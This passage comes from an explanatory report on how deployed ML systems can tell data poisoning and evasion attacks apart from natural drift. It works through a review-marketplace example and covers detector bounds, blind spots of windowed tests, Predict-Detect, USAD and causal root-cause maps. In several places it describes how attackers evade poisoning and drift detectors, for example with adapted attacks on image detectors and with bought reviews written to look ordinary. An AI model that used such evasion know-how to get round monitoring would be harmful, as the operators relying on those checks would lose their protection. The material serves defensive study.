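Moving the centre by one radius now takes 1,000 attack points, and moving it by three takes 3,000. This holds if the detector drops the old centre from its average, and it holds on average if the detector drops a random point. Kloft and Laskov also tried dropping whichever old point was closest to the new one, hoping to preserve more variety, but in simulations the centre still moved in proportion to the number of attack points. On recorded web traffic, an attacker needed to replace at most 35% of the 250 training points.

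These figures assume that the attacker supplies all the new data. A more useful guarantee is possible if the attacker controls only a share ν of them. On average, the attacker's points push the centre forward by ν/n radii per new record, while honest points pull it back by (1 − ν)D/n. The pull grows with D until it balances the push, so the expected displacement never exceeds

ν/(1 − ν).

An attacker who controls 5% of the data can move the centre by about 0.053 radii on average, and one who controls 10% can move it by about 0.11, however long the attack goes on. The shift stays limited because honest data keep arriving and correcting the average.

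The limit assumes that the detector goes on accepting every honest record. In practice, as the centre moves, some honest records may fall outside the accepted distance and stop pulling it back. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a safeguard: when the detector's false-positive rate exceeds a set limit α, it returns to a safe earlier state and stops learning for a while. The bound on the expected displacement then becomes

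(ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α)).

With ν at 5% and α at 0.5%, this comes to 0.058. To estimate the false-positive rate reliably, the paper suggests holding new data back, for example for 24 hours, before learning from it.

The calculated share of traffic that an attacker would need ranged from 5.5% to 15.2% across 20 kinds of attack on web servers. In simulation, the attack that required 15.2% failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%, so the calculated limit was close to the one found in simulation.

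The limit on displacement depends on the attacker's share of the data that a particular detector learns from. That share may exceed 15% even if the attacker cannot supply 15% of a busy website's traffic. A campaign might supply 1% of all the marketplace's reviews but 30% of those for electric bicycles. The expected displacement could not exceed 0.01 radii for a detector covering the whole site, but the limit for a separate bicycle detector would be 0.43. The share must also stay limited over time, which the weekly 2% tolerance for votes does not ensure.

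A more basic weakness of the guarantee is that it assumes the honest data stay centred where they started. If the data drift, the detector begins to reject honest records, and the safeguard stops it from learning just when it needs to adapt. An attacker might also cause such a pause deliberately. Kloft and Laskov mention attacks that use junk data to cause false alarms, but leave them out of their analysis.

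### When the honest data may change too

A recent successor to this work considers models that learn from one batch of data after another without access to earlier batches. Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, analyse methods that choose each new model by minimising

(error on the current batch) + (penalty for moving away from the previous model).

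The model follows the new batch closely when the penalty is small and ignores it when the penalty is infinite. Hu and Duan ask whether some choice of penalties can guarantee that the model's error eventually shrinks to that of the best possible model, despite an attacker.

No penalty is guaranteed in every case to block an attack and still let the model learn if the attacker poisons a constant proportion of the batches and shifts the data in a consistent direction. This is true even when each shift is small, because the shifts are statistically indistinguishable from legitimate changes, so a penalty strong enough to keep the attack out would also keep the model from learning. The proof shows that there are situations in which every such method fails, but it doesn't show that every real system is in one.

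A guarantee is possible if the attacker poisons only a finite number of batches, however strongly. But a large change in the model is hard to interpret, because it could come from a malicious batch or from an honest one correcting the damage from earlier attacks. Hu and Duan's method compares the two most recent updates in a way that cancels out the influence of everything before them, and rejects a batch when the comparison suggests an attack. They also prove a guarantee against frequent poisoning, provided the poisoning is limited in size and adds only noise that averages out to zero.

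A marketplace that retrains every week would therefore have a guarantee that its error shrinks to zero if a campaign poisoned ten weekly batches and then stopped, but not if the campaign went on shifting one batch in ten indefinitely. The damage can still be limited without that guarantee. In Kloft and Laskov's model, a constant attack also leaves a lasting displacement, but ν/(1 − ν) limits its size. That limit depends on their assumption that the honest data don't drift.

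### Blind spots of windowed tests

The slow rise in votes goes undetected because each weekly change is smaller than the tolerance, so a lower tolerance would catch it. Other changes go undetected however sensitive the test is. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, studied detectors that, like most, compare the average distribution of data in one window with the average distribution in another. If the data change within the windows but the averages stay equal, such a detector cannot find the change, even with unlimited data and a perfect measure of difference.

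Hinder and colleagues prove exactly which changes these are for three common designs:

| Reference window | Changes that the detector misses |
|---|---|
| Slides along next to the recent window | Patterns that repeat with a period equal to the window's length |
| Stays fixed | Patterns that repeat in this way after the reference period and have the same average as the reference |
| Keeps growing | Changes confined to the initial reference period, after which the data stay constant at its average |

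A detector that compares each seven-day window with the seven days before it does not register an established difference between weekdays and weekends, because every window contains both. It would also miss manipulation that followed a steady weekly rhythm, though the manipulation could still raise an alarm when it first appeared by changing the weekly average. In simulations with 500 runs per setting, the detectors behaved as the theory predicted, with one exception. Hinder and colleagues caution that changes that are undetectable in theory may be numerically unstable, and so may still be detectable in practice.

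A detector's blind spot can also be useful when it hides normal variation. Hinder and colleagues looked for leaks in a water network, where pressure varies with demand over the day and the week. Their detector flagged weekends when it used one-day windows, but with one-week windows it ignored the weekly cycle and mainly flagged the leak. The operator of a review filter could likewise choose a window length that keeps the normal weekly cycle from being flagged, but would then need another check for manipulation that repeats weekly.

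Adding a second detector with different windows helps, because a change goes unnoticed only if it falls within the blind spots of both. Another option is a test that looks for any change within a single window instead of comparing the averages of two. Hinder and colleagues state that such tests do not have these blind spots.

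## Detectors designed to separate attacks from drift

Each detector below assumes that attacks differ from innocent changes in some way, and works only while attackers cannot remove that difference or do not bother to.

### Treating poisoned records as noise

Korycki and Krawczyk built a detector that should raise an alarm when the real data change but not when someone injects poisoned records. It is designed to keep poisoned records from influencing its model of normal data, and it does not label changes as "attack" or "drift". The design assumes that poisoned records are extreme compared with other records of their class, or that some of their features look like random noise.

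The detector is a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small neural network that learns which values tend to occur together. One layer holds a record's features, another holds its class, and a hidden layer connects the two. The network assigns an energy to every combination of values, with lower energies for more probable combinations. Training lowers the energy of combinations that occur in the data. If most long, detailed reviews in the training data came from old accounts and were genuine, that combination would have a low energy after training.

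To check a new record, the detector passes it to the hidden layer and then uses the hidden layer to restore the features and the class. The reconstruction error is

R = √(sum of squared errors in the features + sum of squared errors in the class).

Suppose a review has two features with values 0.8 and 0.1, and its class is genuine, written as (1, 0). If the network restores the features as 0.7 and 0.3 and the class as (0.6, 0.4), the reconstruction error is R = √(0.01 + 0.04 + 0.16 + 0.16) ≈ 0.61. The detector needs labels to compute R, but because R includes the class, it can rise when familiar text starts to arrive with unfamiliar labels, a change that comparing inputs alone would miss.

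A single record gives little information about drift, so the detector averages R over batches of 25 to 100 records and fits a straight line to the averages of recent batches. The slope of this line is the trend. A slope of 0.02 means the error grows by 0.02 per batch. The detector adjusts the number of batches it uses with the adaptive-window method behind ADWIN.

The last step compares the trends of successive batches with a Granger causality test, which checks whether one series of values helps to forecast another. If the earlier trend helps to forecast the later one, the detector treats the stream as stable; otherwise, it raises an alarm. Because a steady rise in the error is easy to forecast, the detector might miss a campaign that grew by the same amount every week, or a real drift that progressed evenly.

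This basic procedure does not prevent the detector from learning to treat poisoned records as normal. Korycki and Krawczyk also tested this version, and it did only slightly better than existing detectors. They then made two additions to it.

The first, soft truncation, limits the influence of extreme records on training. An ordinary average minimises the sum of squared distances to the data, so a single extreme value can move it a long way. If nine records have a loss of 0.1 and one has a loss of 5, the average is 0.59. Replacing the square with a function that grows more slowly makes the estimate less sensitive to extreme values. Minimising the sum of plain distances, for example, gives 0.1. The detector uses an estimate of this kind to scale how strongly each batch can change the detector's weights.

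The other addition, gating, gives each feature a switch. While the switch is on, the detector learns from the feature as usual. When a value looks corrupted, the switch turns off, and the detector treats the value as noise from a separate bell-shaped distribution. If a group of reviews arrived with implausible account ages, the detector could ignore the ages and still learn from the text.

An attacker can avoid producing extreme or noisy records. For example, a seller can pay people to write moderate reviews of ordinary length from accounts of ordinary age. A false label makes an ordinary review unusual, but the combination stops being unusual if enough bought accounts supply the same false label. The protections may also make the detector learn too slowly from honest data, such as the first reviews of electric bicycles, which may be extreme compared with older reviews.

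### What the Boltzmann-machine experiments measured

Korycki and Krawczyk compared their detector with five others on 12 data streams of 1 million to 9.6 million records each. Six streams were artificial, and the rest came from real sources, including particle physics, protein structure, laboratory sensors and network intrusions. They paired every detector with the same type of classifier, a decision tree that learns from a stream, and tuned each detector separately for each stream.

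No real benchmark for adversarial drift existed, so the researchers created the attacks themselves. In instance-based poisoning, they picked 5% to 25% of the records at random and changed each label to another random class. In concept-based poisoning, they injected between 10 and 100 artificial groups of 250 records each.

With 5% or 10% of the labels flipped, all the detectors gave acceptable results. At higher rates, the classifiers paired with the five rival detectors deteriorated, in many cases almost to random guessing. The classifier paired with the new detector showed no sharp decline even at 25%. The injected groups did more damage, and the classifier performed worse than random guessing with any of the rival detectors. This is surprising because even 100 groups contain only 25,000 records, or 2.5% of the shortest streams.

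These results measure the classifier's accuracy, which is only indirect evidence of how well the detector works. The experiments did not measure how many real drifts the detector caught or how many attacks it correctly ignored. A detector that separates attacks from drift should keep accuracy high, but a detector that rarely raises any alarm might also do so on a stream that changes little. For two of the real streams, the paper lists the type of drift as unknown.

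The attacks were also easier to resist than a determined attacker's would be. Nobody chose the false labels to evade this detector, and the injected groups came from artificial data generators, so they may differ from the real data in ways that a campaign copying satisfied customers would not.

A further problem affects the paper's main measure of robustness, called Relative Loss of Robustness. For a given level of poisoning it is

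(accuracy on clean data − accuracy on poisoned data) / accuracy on clean data.

If accuracy falls from 90% to 72%, the relative loss is 0.2. A lower value is therefore better, and zero means the poisoning did no harm. But the tables rank the highest value first. With flipped labels, the new detector scores between 0.69 and 0.95, while the lowest-ranked rival scores between 0.40 and 0.73. The definition would make the new detector the least robust of the six.

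The formula for combining several levels of poisoning doesn't fit the tables either. It multiplies the loss at each level by a weight, adds the results, and divides by the number of levels. The weights add up to 1, so with five equally weighted levels the result cannot exceed 0.2, and the printed formula could not have produced a score of 0.95. When Korycki and Krawczyk revised the paper for publication, they kept the formula and the claim that their detector does best on this measure.

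The tables may actually show the share of accuracy each classifier retained. That would agree with the accuracy results, but the paper does not confirm it. It is safer to use the scores only to rank the methods, assuming higher is better, than to read them as percentages of accuracy kept or lost.

Under that assumption, soft truncation alone did better than gating alone on all 12 streams with flipped labels, and gating alone did better on all 12 with injected groups. Using both additions was best in every case. Korycki and Krawczyk explain that truncation filters out individual records that differ from the core of their class, whereas the noise model behind gating can represent a whole group of poisoned records.

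### Hiding half the features from the attacker

In *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, Sethi and Kantardzic (2018) say that adversarial drift changes only the malicious records, depends on the classifier in use, and matters only if it makes that classifier perform worse. To get past a particular classifier, an attacker has to learn what it responds to, so operators have some control over which attacks appear through their choice of classifier.

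Their toy example has two yes-or-no features. A legitimate record is (1, 1) and a malicious one is (0, 0). If the classifier uses both features, an attacker can discover by trial and error that (1, 1) gets through, and the attack is then identical to legitimate data. If the classifier uses only the first feature, the attacker learns to set it to 1 but finds out nothing about the second. Some attacks will then be (1, 0), a combination that neither group contained before.

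The simpler classifier is easier to fool, but the operator has a chance of noticing the attack. Sethi and Kantardzic accept this tradeoff because an attack that perfectly imitates legitimate data also prevents recovery. Retraining on the same features can't help if those features no longer differ between the two classes.

Their method, Predict-Detect, ranks the features by how well each one separates the classes and assigns them alternately to two models. The prediction model gives the answers that users see. The detection model classifies the same records using the remaining features, but its answers stay hidden. An attacker who has learned to fool the prediction model will probably fool the detection model only some of the time, so the two should start to disagree more often.

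The system tracks the disagreement with a running average,

D_t = (1 − 1/N) × D_{t−1} + (1/N) × d_t,

where d_t is 1 if the models disagree on record t and 0 if they agree. In the experiments N was 500. The system suspects drift when D moves more than three standard deviations from its normal level, which it estimates from the training data. Suppose the two models normally disagree on 4% of reviews, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. If a campaign raises the disagreement to 20%, D passes 7% after about 100 reviews.

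The system requests labels only then, so it needs none during quiet periods. If the labels show that the prediction model's accuracy has fallen by more than a set amount, the system retrains both models.

To test this, Sethi and Kantardzic simulated an attacker on streams of 20,000 records. The attacker began probing the prediction model at record 1,000 and started the main attack at record 10,000. It kept only the attack records it was confident would succeed. The data came from an artificial set, mouse movements by people and bots, phishing and ordinary web pages, and handwritten zeros and eights. The table gives average accuracy over ten runs.

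| Data | No updating | Margin-density detector | Predict-Detect | Label for every record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 74.2% | 74.2% | 93.7% | 95.7% |
| Mouse movements | 74.3% | 73.9% | 96.5% | 97.7% |
| Web pages | 68.9% | 68.5% | 91.3% | 93.8% |
| Digits | 71.9% | 71.7% | 92.9% | 95.6% |

Predict-Detect flagged all four attacks using labels for only 2.5% of the records, or 500 per stream. The margin-density detector, an earlier design by the same researchers, missed all four. It counts records in the region where the classifier is uncertain, on the assumption that a harmful change will put more records there, but the simulated attacker avoided that region.

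Predict-Detect assumes that attackers learn by probing the prediction model. Probing can't show them how much the hidden features matter, but they may not need to know. A seller who recruits real customers with old accounts and normal shopping histories can get past both models without understanding either. The separation is also weaker when hidden and visible features are correlated, because an attacker who imitates the visible ones may also reproduce the hidden ones.

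After an attack, the system can keep the original split between hidden features and those used for prediction, or rank the features again and make a new one. The table shows results for a new split, which gave higher accuracy on three of the four datasets. But a new split can also move hidden features into the prediction model, where an attacker can probe them. Sethi and Kantardzic had found no documented attack that combined information from several rounds in this way, but they still advise keeping the old split when it works well enough.

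Their results don't establish that the method can separate attacks from drift. In the simulated streams, the legitimate records never drifted, so an attack was the only possible cause of a lasting rise in disagreement. In the marketplace, the vocabulary of bicycle reviews might cause errors in a model that relies on certain words but not in the other model. A broken parser could do the same. The labels requested afterwards would show whether the review filter had got worse, but not what caused the decline.

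### Looking for traces of an attack in images

Some attacks leave traces because of how they work. In one common kind of evasion, the attacker makes small changes to an image, often too small for a person to notice, until a classifier gets it wrong. The marketplace might face such images if it used a classifier to block photographs of banned goods. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a batch of images contains altered ones by comparing it with a reference set of clean images.

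Earlier methods of this type mostly used maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which Zhou and colleagues consider poorly suited to the task because it responds mainly to shifts in the features' average, while altered images may differ in other ways. In their tests, an MMD-based method detected 91% of adversarial batches of 100 images but only 59% of batches of 20. They propose two other statistics, both calculated from features in the classifier's second-to-last layer.

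Variance discrepancy compares how widely the images in each set are spread. The spread of a set is

V = (average similarity of each image to itself) − (average similarity between different images),

and the statistic is the squared difference between the two spreads. With the similarity function they use, an image's similarity to itself is always 1. If different clean images have an average similarity of 0.6 and different images in the new batch have one of 0.5, the spreads are 0.4 and 0.5, and the statistic is 0.01.

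Perturbation-based covariance discrepancy compares how stable images are under random noise. It makes several copies of each image, adds different noise to each, and records how the features vary across the copies. It then applies MMD to these patterns of variation instead of to the features themselves. The reasoning is that an altered image often lies close to the boundary between two classes, where a little noise can have a large effect.

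USAD combines the two statistics and gives less weight to information they share. It sets the alarm threshold the same way as the ordinary MMD test, and in the main experiments the threshold allowed false alarms on 5% of clean batches.

On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, USAD detected essentially every batch of ten altered images when the attacker could change each colour value by at most 4 steps out of 255. A leading MMD-based method detected 29%. When only 10 of the 50 images in a batch were altered, USAD detected 35% of the batches, while variance discrepancy, one of the statistics it combines, detected 78% on its own. Combining statistics therefore doesn't always improve detection, and an attacker can make detection much harder by mixing altered images with many ordinary ones.

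Zhou and colleagues also tested attackers who knew which statistic the detector used and tried to keep it low while still fooling the classifier:

| Statistic | Batch size | Ordinary attack detected | Adapted attack detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance discrepancy | 10 | 100% | 19% |
| Variance discrepancy | 50 | 100% | 61% |
| Covariance discrepancy | 10 | 49% | 39% |
| Covariance discrepancy | 50 | 100% | 91% |
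| USAD | 10 | 100% | 82% |
| USAD | 50 | 100% | 100% |

An attacker doesn't have to produce images with an unusual spread. Changing the attack removed most of that trace in small batches. Hiding both traces at once was harder, at least for the attacks tested, and they failed to do it, although a better attack might succeed.

USAD's guarantee about false alarms doesn't show that it can distinguish an attack from harmless drift. The guarantee applies only if the new images come from the same distribution as the reference set. If they don't, an alarm may correctly detect a harmless change. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Their test formally checks whether two distributions are equal, not whether anyone attacked the system.

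They also examined one benign shift and report that both statistics still separated its batches from adversarial ones very well. That is more direct evidence than Sethi and Kantardzic's streams could provide, but success with one shift doesn't show that the statistics can separate benign shifts from attacks in general. The result depends on how much the shift changes the spread of the features or their response to noise.

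Other innocent shifts could change these measures more. If sellers began uploading mostly photographs of bicycles, the images would become more alike and their spread would probably fall. Variance discrepancy squares the difference, so a fall counts as much as an equal rise. Grainy photographs taken at night might make the features less stable. A different attack might also change the measures less than the one in the comparison. A harmless batch could then score above a threshold that separates one shift from one attack, and an adversarial batch could score below it. Testing for this would require many natural shifts and many attacks, including attacks designed to resemble a natural shift.

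### When an attack must pass two checks

USAD's result against adapted attacks suggests that an attacker who can pass either of two checks alone may still struggle to pass both at once. The malware experiments by Yang, Lie and Papernot, described in the previous section, sometimes showed the same pattern with a classifier and a separate drift detector.

A second check is most useful when passing it makes the first one harder to pass. In the malware experiments, this happened with a small drift detector but not with a larger one, so an operator would have to test the combination in use against attackers who know about both checks.

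Two checks can also miss the same attack. The marketplace might use one model to check the text of reviews and another to check account histories. A seller who paid established customers to write in their own words could pass both, because requiring a natural style doesn't make established accounts harder to find. The second check would still make the campaign more expensive, since the seller could no longer use newly created accounts.

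The drift detector in the malware study chose which programs a human analyst should inspect, a more modest task than separating attacks from drift. A harmless program of a new kind could look as unfamiliar as a malicious one. A mistaken choice wasted some of the analyst's time but didn't automatically cause the program to be rejected or added to the training data. This works only while the analyst has time to inspect the programs that matter. If the analyst can inspect 500 programs and 600 harmless new ones look less familiar than the malware, the analyst won't get to the malware.

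## Finding the cause of an alarm

Operators have no standard procedure for finding out what caused an alarm. In 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held three workshops on monitoring AI systems after deployment and collected 87 papers on the subject. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published as NIST AI 800-4, summarises the results. One attendee found it "Unclear… what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". Others asked who is responsible for dealing with incidents and who can act on monitoring results.

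Investigators also lack evidence. The correct answers needed to check a system's outputs are often late, expensive or unavailable. Logs are scattered across a distributed system and are hard to combine. Operators often can't see how software from outside suppliers uses their data, and suppliers release new features faster than operators can adapt their monitoring. These findings come from workshop notes and published papers, so they show which difficulties practitioners mention but don't measure how often those difficulties make an investigation fail.

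Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories, and put drift under functionality and attacks under security. The difficulties they list for these two categories don't include deciding which one an alarm belongs to. If a company divides its teams the same way, the team that watches accuracy and the team that watches for intruders could each have only part of the evidence about an alarm's cause.

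Many operators don't keep the records they would need to find the cause of an alarm. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven focus groups with 37 practitioners from six organisations, including banks and online retailers. In six of the groups, teams tracked summary figures for their model's predictions, which could raise an alarm. Fewer groups mentioned records that could explain one. Two mentioned a graph showing which operations produced which data, and one mentioned recording the version of the rules that turn predictions into actions.

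One practitioner in *It Comes in Notebooks* (2026) had an alert for a drop in the number of claims the system approved automatically, which could indicate more fraud. Another had alerts for missing data in incoming feeds. Missing data might also stop a system from approving claims, so a drop in approvals alone would not show whether the cause was fraud or a broken feed.

### Causal system maps

Leest and colleagues propose making the search for a cause more systematic with causal system maps, diagrams of what influences what in a system and in the world around it. Their example is a company that predicts which customers are likely to leave and sends them promotions.

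The map's data variables are the outputs of processing steps, such as activity counts, risk scores and decisions about whom to contact. Modulator variables are conditions that affect how a step works, such as the model version or the age of the data. Random variables represent facts about the outside world, such as how active customers really are. The company can observe these facts only through its data, so the map links each random variable to the data variable that measures it.

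Engineers look at the map in separate views. An overview shows only each subsystem's final output: features from the data pipeline, predictions from the model, and decisions from the application. More detailed views show the steps and modulators inside each subsystem. The environment view shows how outside factors affect one another, for example how customers' age affects their activity.

Every variable X has a mechanism, P(X | causes of X), which describes how X depends on the variables that point to it. If young customers are more active and more of them join, total activity rises even though the mechanism linking age to activity is unchanged. If activity rises while the mix of ages stays the same, either that mechanism has changed or the map is missing a cause.

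To find out which mechanism is responsible, engineers can swap old and new mechanisms and see how the result changes. Suppose the share of reviews that the marketplace holds for a moderator rises from 5% to 12% in a week when the reviews and the filter's model both changed. The engineers calculate the share for every combination:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier reviews | 5% | 6% |
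| This week's reviews | 10% | 12% |

The new reviews add 5 points with the old model and 6 with the new one, an average of 5.5. The new model adds 1 point on the earlier reviews and 2 on the new ones, an average of 1.5. These averages, called Shapley values, add up to the full 7-point rise. The engineers should therefore look at the reviews first.

The search for a cause starts in the overview. If a subsystem's output has changed but its inputs have not, the cause is inside that subsystem, and its team investigates. If the inputs changed first, the shift came from upstream, and the search moves there. In the promotions example, the model that ranks offers may produce unusual rankings because another team has changed its policy on which customers to contact. The ranking model then has no fault to repair, although it may not work well for the new group of customers.

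Next, the engineers open the detailed view of the subsystem where the change began. If a modulator such as the rate of parsing errors accounts for the shift, they have found the cause. If an intermediate result has changed but no modulator explains it, they have to inspect that step by hand. If the change is already present in the data entering the pipeline, it could come from how the company collects data or from the outside world.

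The engineers turn to the environment view only after ruling out internal causes. If a known outside factor explains the shift, as when poor service makes customers less active, they treat it as natural change and decide whether it will last long enough to justify retraining. If activity has changed but none of its known causes has, Leest and colleagues classify the result as "cannot determine". The cause may be an internal fault that the engineers missed or an outside influence that the environment view doesn't include.

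The paper contains no experiments and doesn't consider attacks. Bought reviews enter through the same form as honest ones, so a correct trace would rule out the parser and end in the environment view. If no known factor explained the change in reviews, the result would be "cannot determine". But if the campaign began the same week the marketplace launched its bicycle category, the engineers might attribute the whole change to the launch and retrain on the bought reviews.

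*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) suggests that such maps could prevent unnecessary retraining. But to build one, a company must be able to trace data from collection to decision, and Leest and colleagues describe doing this for individual records as an open problem. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 sources and found none that covered an entire system. Of the 78 that presented a monitoring approach or tool, only nine evaluated it in live production.

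### Counterfactual model testing

Even when engineers know what changed, they may not know how much it matters. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) estimates how well a model is performing before new labels arrive, and how much each possible repair would help. It distinguishes changes in the population (the people or events the data describe) from changes in how the pipeline records them.

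The main example is a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. Recorded listening may fall because subscribers listen less, and subscribers who listen less are more likely to leave. It may also fall because a join, the step that matches subscribers to their listening records, fails and fills the gaps with zeros. The recorded data can look the same in both cases, but a failed join doesn't make anyone more likely to leave.

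Assuming the wrong cause leads to poor estimates of a model's performance. The researchers estimated the model's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged cases that are right with the share of true cases found. A method that assumes only the population has changed was off by 0.01 on average when that was true, but by 0.16 when the join had failed for half the records. A method that assumes only the recording has changed was off by 0.05 when the join had failed and by 0.41 when the population had changed.

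Counterfactual model testing reproduces both kinds of change on older data with known answers:

1. Engineers choose a reference batch with labels and a recent batch without them.
2. They compare the pipeline's own records for the two periods, such as the share of failed joins, the age of stored data and the program versions, to find out which steps changed.
3. They reproduce those changes in the reference batch. If customers' ages have gone missing from another 60% of recent records, they delete the age from 60% of the reference records and fill the gaps in the way the live pipeline does.
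4. They weight the reference records to match the recent population, using only data that the faults have not affected. A group that was 2% of the reference batch and is 20% of the recent one gets a weight of 10.
5. They run the model on the altered records and compare its answers with the known labels, which gives an estimate of current performance.
6. They undo one fault, leave everything else as it was, and run the test again. The improvement is the estimated gain from repairing that fault.

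The weights matter because the same repair can help some groups more than others. Suppose the broken parser lowers the review filter's accuracy from 80% to 60% on battery reviews and from 94% to 92% on all others. If battery reviews make up 2% of all reviews, fixing the parser would raise overall accuracy by 2.4 points. If they make up 20%, the fix would raise overall accuracy by 5.6 points, from 85.6% to 91.2%.

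Leest and colleagues tested the method on 12 prediction tasks from TableShift, a collection of datasets in which the population differs, for example, between regions. They also used data on music subscriptions, trip durations and loan defaults. They added six simulated faults to these real datasets: a missing field, a failed join, an out-of-date snapshot, a delay in processing events, a changed conversion table, and a software update that reached only some records. The models were linear models, decision trees combined using LightGBM, and small neural networks.

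The table gives the average error, in points on a 100-point F1 scale, when the fault was a missing field or a failed join.

| How the researchers estimated performance | TableShift | Subscriptions | Loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume no change | 4.81 | 11.21 | 2.90 |
| Assume only the population changed | 3.99 | 9.87 | 3.45 |
| Assume only the recording changed | 12.22 | 15.71 | 4.22 |
| Reproduce both changes | 2.63 | 6.84 | 3.39 |

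Reproducing both changes usually gave the best estimate, but assuming that nothing had changed worked better for the loans. An error of nearly 7 points on the subscription data is still large if the operator wants to detect a 5-point decline.

The estimates of repair gains also improved when the tests reproduced the new population, for every combination of dataset, type of fault and performance measure in the results. For the subscription data with missing values, the average error in the estimated gain fell from 2.36 to 1.55 points. When four faults occurred at once, the estimates got worse as the tests left out more of the faults.

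In week 6 of a simulated 12-week deployment of the subscription model, one join failed for many records. Repairing it would have helped little, while correcting a table of payment types would have helped most. By week 12, replacing an out-of-date activity snapshot would have lowered the F1 score. Engineers who repaired the most visible fault first, or assumed that every repair helps, could have made poor choices. The method missed a sharp decline in week 8, when the share of subscribers who left nearly doubled from the week before, and the researchers don't know why.

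The main experiments assume that engineers have already identified the faults correctly. They include no attacks, and the method doesn't cover corrupted labels. So there is no evidence that either causal system maps or counterfactual model testing can recognise manipulation.

Manipulation could also make the performance estimates wrong. The weighting in step 4 assumes that records with the same measured features are as likely to have a given label as before. A paid campaign that copies satisfied customers' phrases breaks this assumption. The test would still treat most reviews with those phrases as honest, so it could report good performance while the filter let the campaign through.

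### Tracing the alarm in the review filter

Suppose the marketplace's alarm goes off because unfamiliar words have risen from 10 to 30 per 1,000. The engineers have kept the forms as customers submitted them, so they can run this week's forms through last month's parser. The rate falls only to 28, which means the new parser accounts for 2 of the 20 extra words. If the rate had fallen back to 10, the engineers could have repaired the parser and ended the investigation.

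They then look for outside causes. The marketplace has just launched its bicycle category, and excluding the bicycle reviews lowers the rate to 14, so the launch accounts for another 14 of the extra words. The remaining 4 come mostly from reviews of one seller's garden tools, and neither the parser nor the launch explains them.

The result for this part of the trace is "cannot determine". The seller may have bought reviews, or a television programme may have introduced gardeners to a new kind of tool and its vocabulary. The engineers could easily have missed this question, because the parser and the launch together explain 80% of the change.

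Removing the bicycle reviews could also hide a campaign by a bicycle seller. The engineers should compare the reviews with data that a launch and a campaign would affect differently, such as sales. If a seller has sold 200 bicycles and received 350 reviews, the launch can't explain all the reviews unless the site accepts them from people who bought the bicycle elsewhere.

### Signs of manipulation and their innocent explanations

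Tracing can show that the garden-tool reviews are unusual and that the parser didn't cause the anomaly. To judge whether somebody changed them deliberately, the marketplace needs evidence about who wrote the reviews and why. Several signs would make manipulation more likely, but each has an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | Records that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Most of the reviews come from new accounts | A new product has attracted first-time customers | Purchases and deliveries for those accounts |
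| Many reviews arrive within the same hour | The marketplace asked all recent buyers for a review at once | The log of emails sent |
| The reviews change soon after each filter update | Honest customers rewrite reviews that the filter blocked | Submissions saved before filtering |
| The reviews use similar phrases | The review form suggests wording, or customers copy the product description | Earlier versions of the form and description |
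| One seller receives nearly all the praise | The seller offered a discount and sold more | Prices and sales by week |
| Shoppers' labels contradict those of moderators | Shoppers haven't heard about a new rule | The date of the rule and the voting history of each account |

A change that follows a filter update may come from an attacker responding to the new filter, but the update itself can also cause it, because the filter affects which data the marketplace sees later. Leest and colleagues describe how a system's own decisions can change the cases that reach its models. If an updated filter holds more reviews that contain links, fewer published reviews will contain links the next day, even if customers write as before. The marketplace can rule this out by comparing all submitted reviews instead of only the published ones.

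It could also release a filter update in half its product categories, chosen at random. If the reviews then changed only in those categories, the writers were probably reacting to the filter. That still wouldn't prove bad intent, because an honest customer whose review disappears may try again with different words.

The absence of these signs is only weak evidence against manipulation, because a seller can pay owners of old accounts to post on different days.

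### How much a sign should count

How strongly a sign suggests an attack depends on how common attacks are among alarms. Suppose 1% of alarms come from attacks, and a concentration of new accounts appears in 90% of attacks and 10% of other alarms. Out of 1,000 alarms, 10 are attacks and 9 of these show the sign. So do 99 of the other 990. The probability that an alarm with this sign is an attack is

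9 / (9 + 99) ≈ 8.3%.

This is the sign's positive predictive value, the share of alarms showing the sign that are attacks. Although the sign is nine times as common in attacks as in other alarms, 11 out of 12 alarms that show it are not attacks.

Now suppose the reviews also arrive within the same hour, and this sign is equally strong and independent of the first. It appears in 90% of the 9 attacks and 10% of the 99 other alarms, so the expected numbers are 8.1 and 9.9. The probability becomes

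8.1 / (8.1 + 9.9) = 45%.

A third independent sign of the same strength would raise the probability of an attack to 88%. These figures assume that the signs are independent both among innocent alarms and among attacks. Within each group, alarms with many new accounts must be no more likely than the rest to show coordinated timing.

Real signs are seldom independent, because one event often causes several of them. When the marketplace launches its bicycle category, it attracts new customers and later sends them all a request for reviews. New accounts and coordinated timing then appear together without an attack. If 60% of the innocent alarms that show the first sign also show the second, the expected number of innocent alarms with both is 59.4 instead of 9.9. The probability of an attack is then 8.1/67.5, or 12%, even though each sign alone is as strong as before.

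The team can look for evidence that the launch wouldn't produce. If it has already counted new accounts, measuring the accounts' average age adds almost nothing. Finding an advertisement that offers money for reviews of the seller's garden tools would be much more useful, because neither a launch nor a broken parser would lead to one.

The other numbers are also uncertain. If attackers learn to avoid new accounts, so that the sign appears in only 30% of attacks, the calculated probability of an attack falls from 8.3% to 2.9%. If 10% of alarms were attacks instead of 1%, one sign at its original strength would raise the probability to 50%. A marketplace estimates this base rate from past investigations, but if it mistook some campaigns for drift, its estimate will be too low. The lack of correct answers, which Rao and colleagues describe as an obstacle to measuring performance, also makes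 the base rate hard to estimate.

### Acting before the cause is known

The marketplace has to do something with the new reviews before the investigation ends. Naveed and colleagues list five possible responses to a problem: repairing data, changing the configuration, returning to an earlier model, retraining, and limiting what a system may do. While the cause is unknown, it makes sense to prefer responses the marketplace can reverse.

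| Provisional response | Cost if the cause is drift | Cost if the cause is an attack |
|---|---|---|
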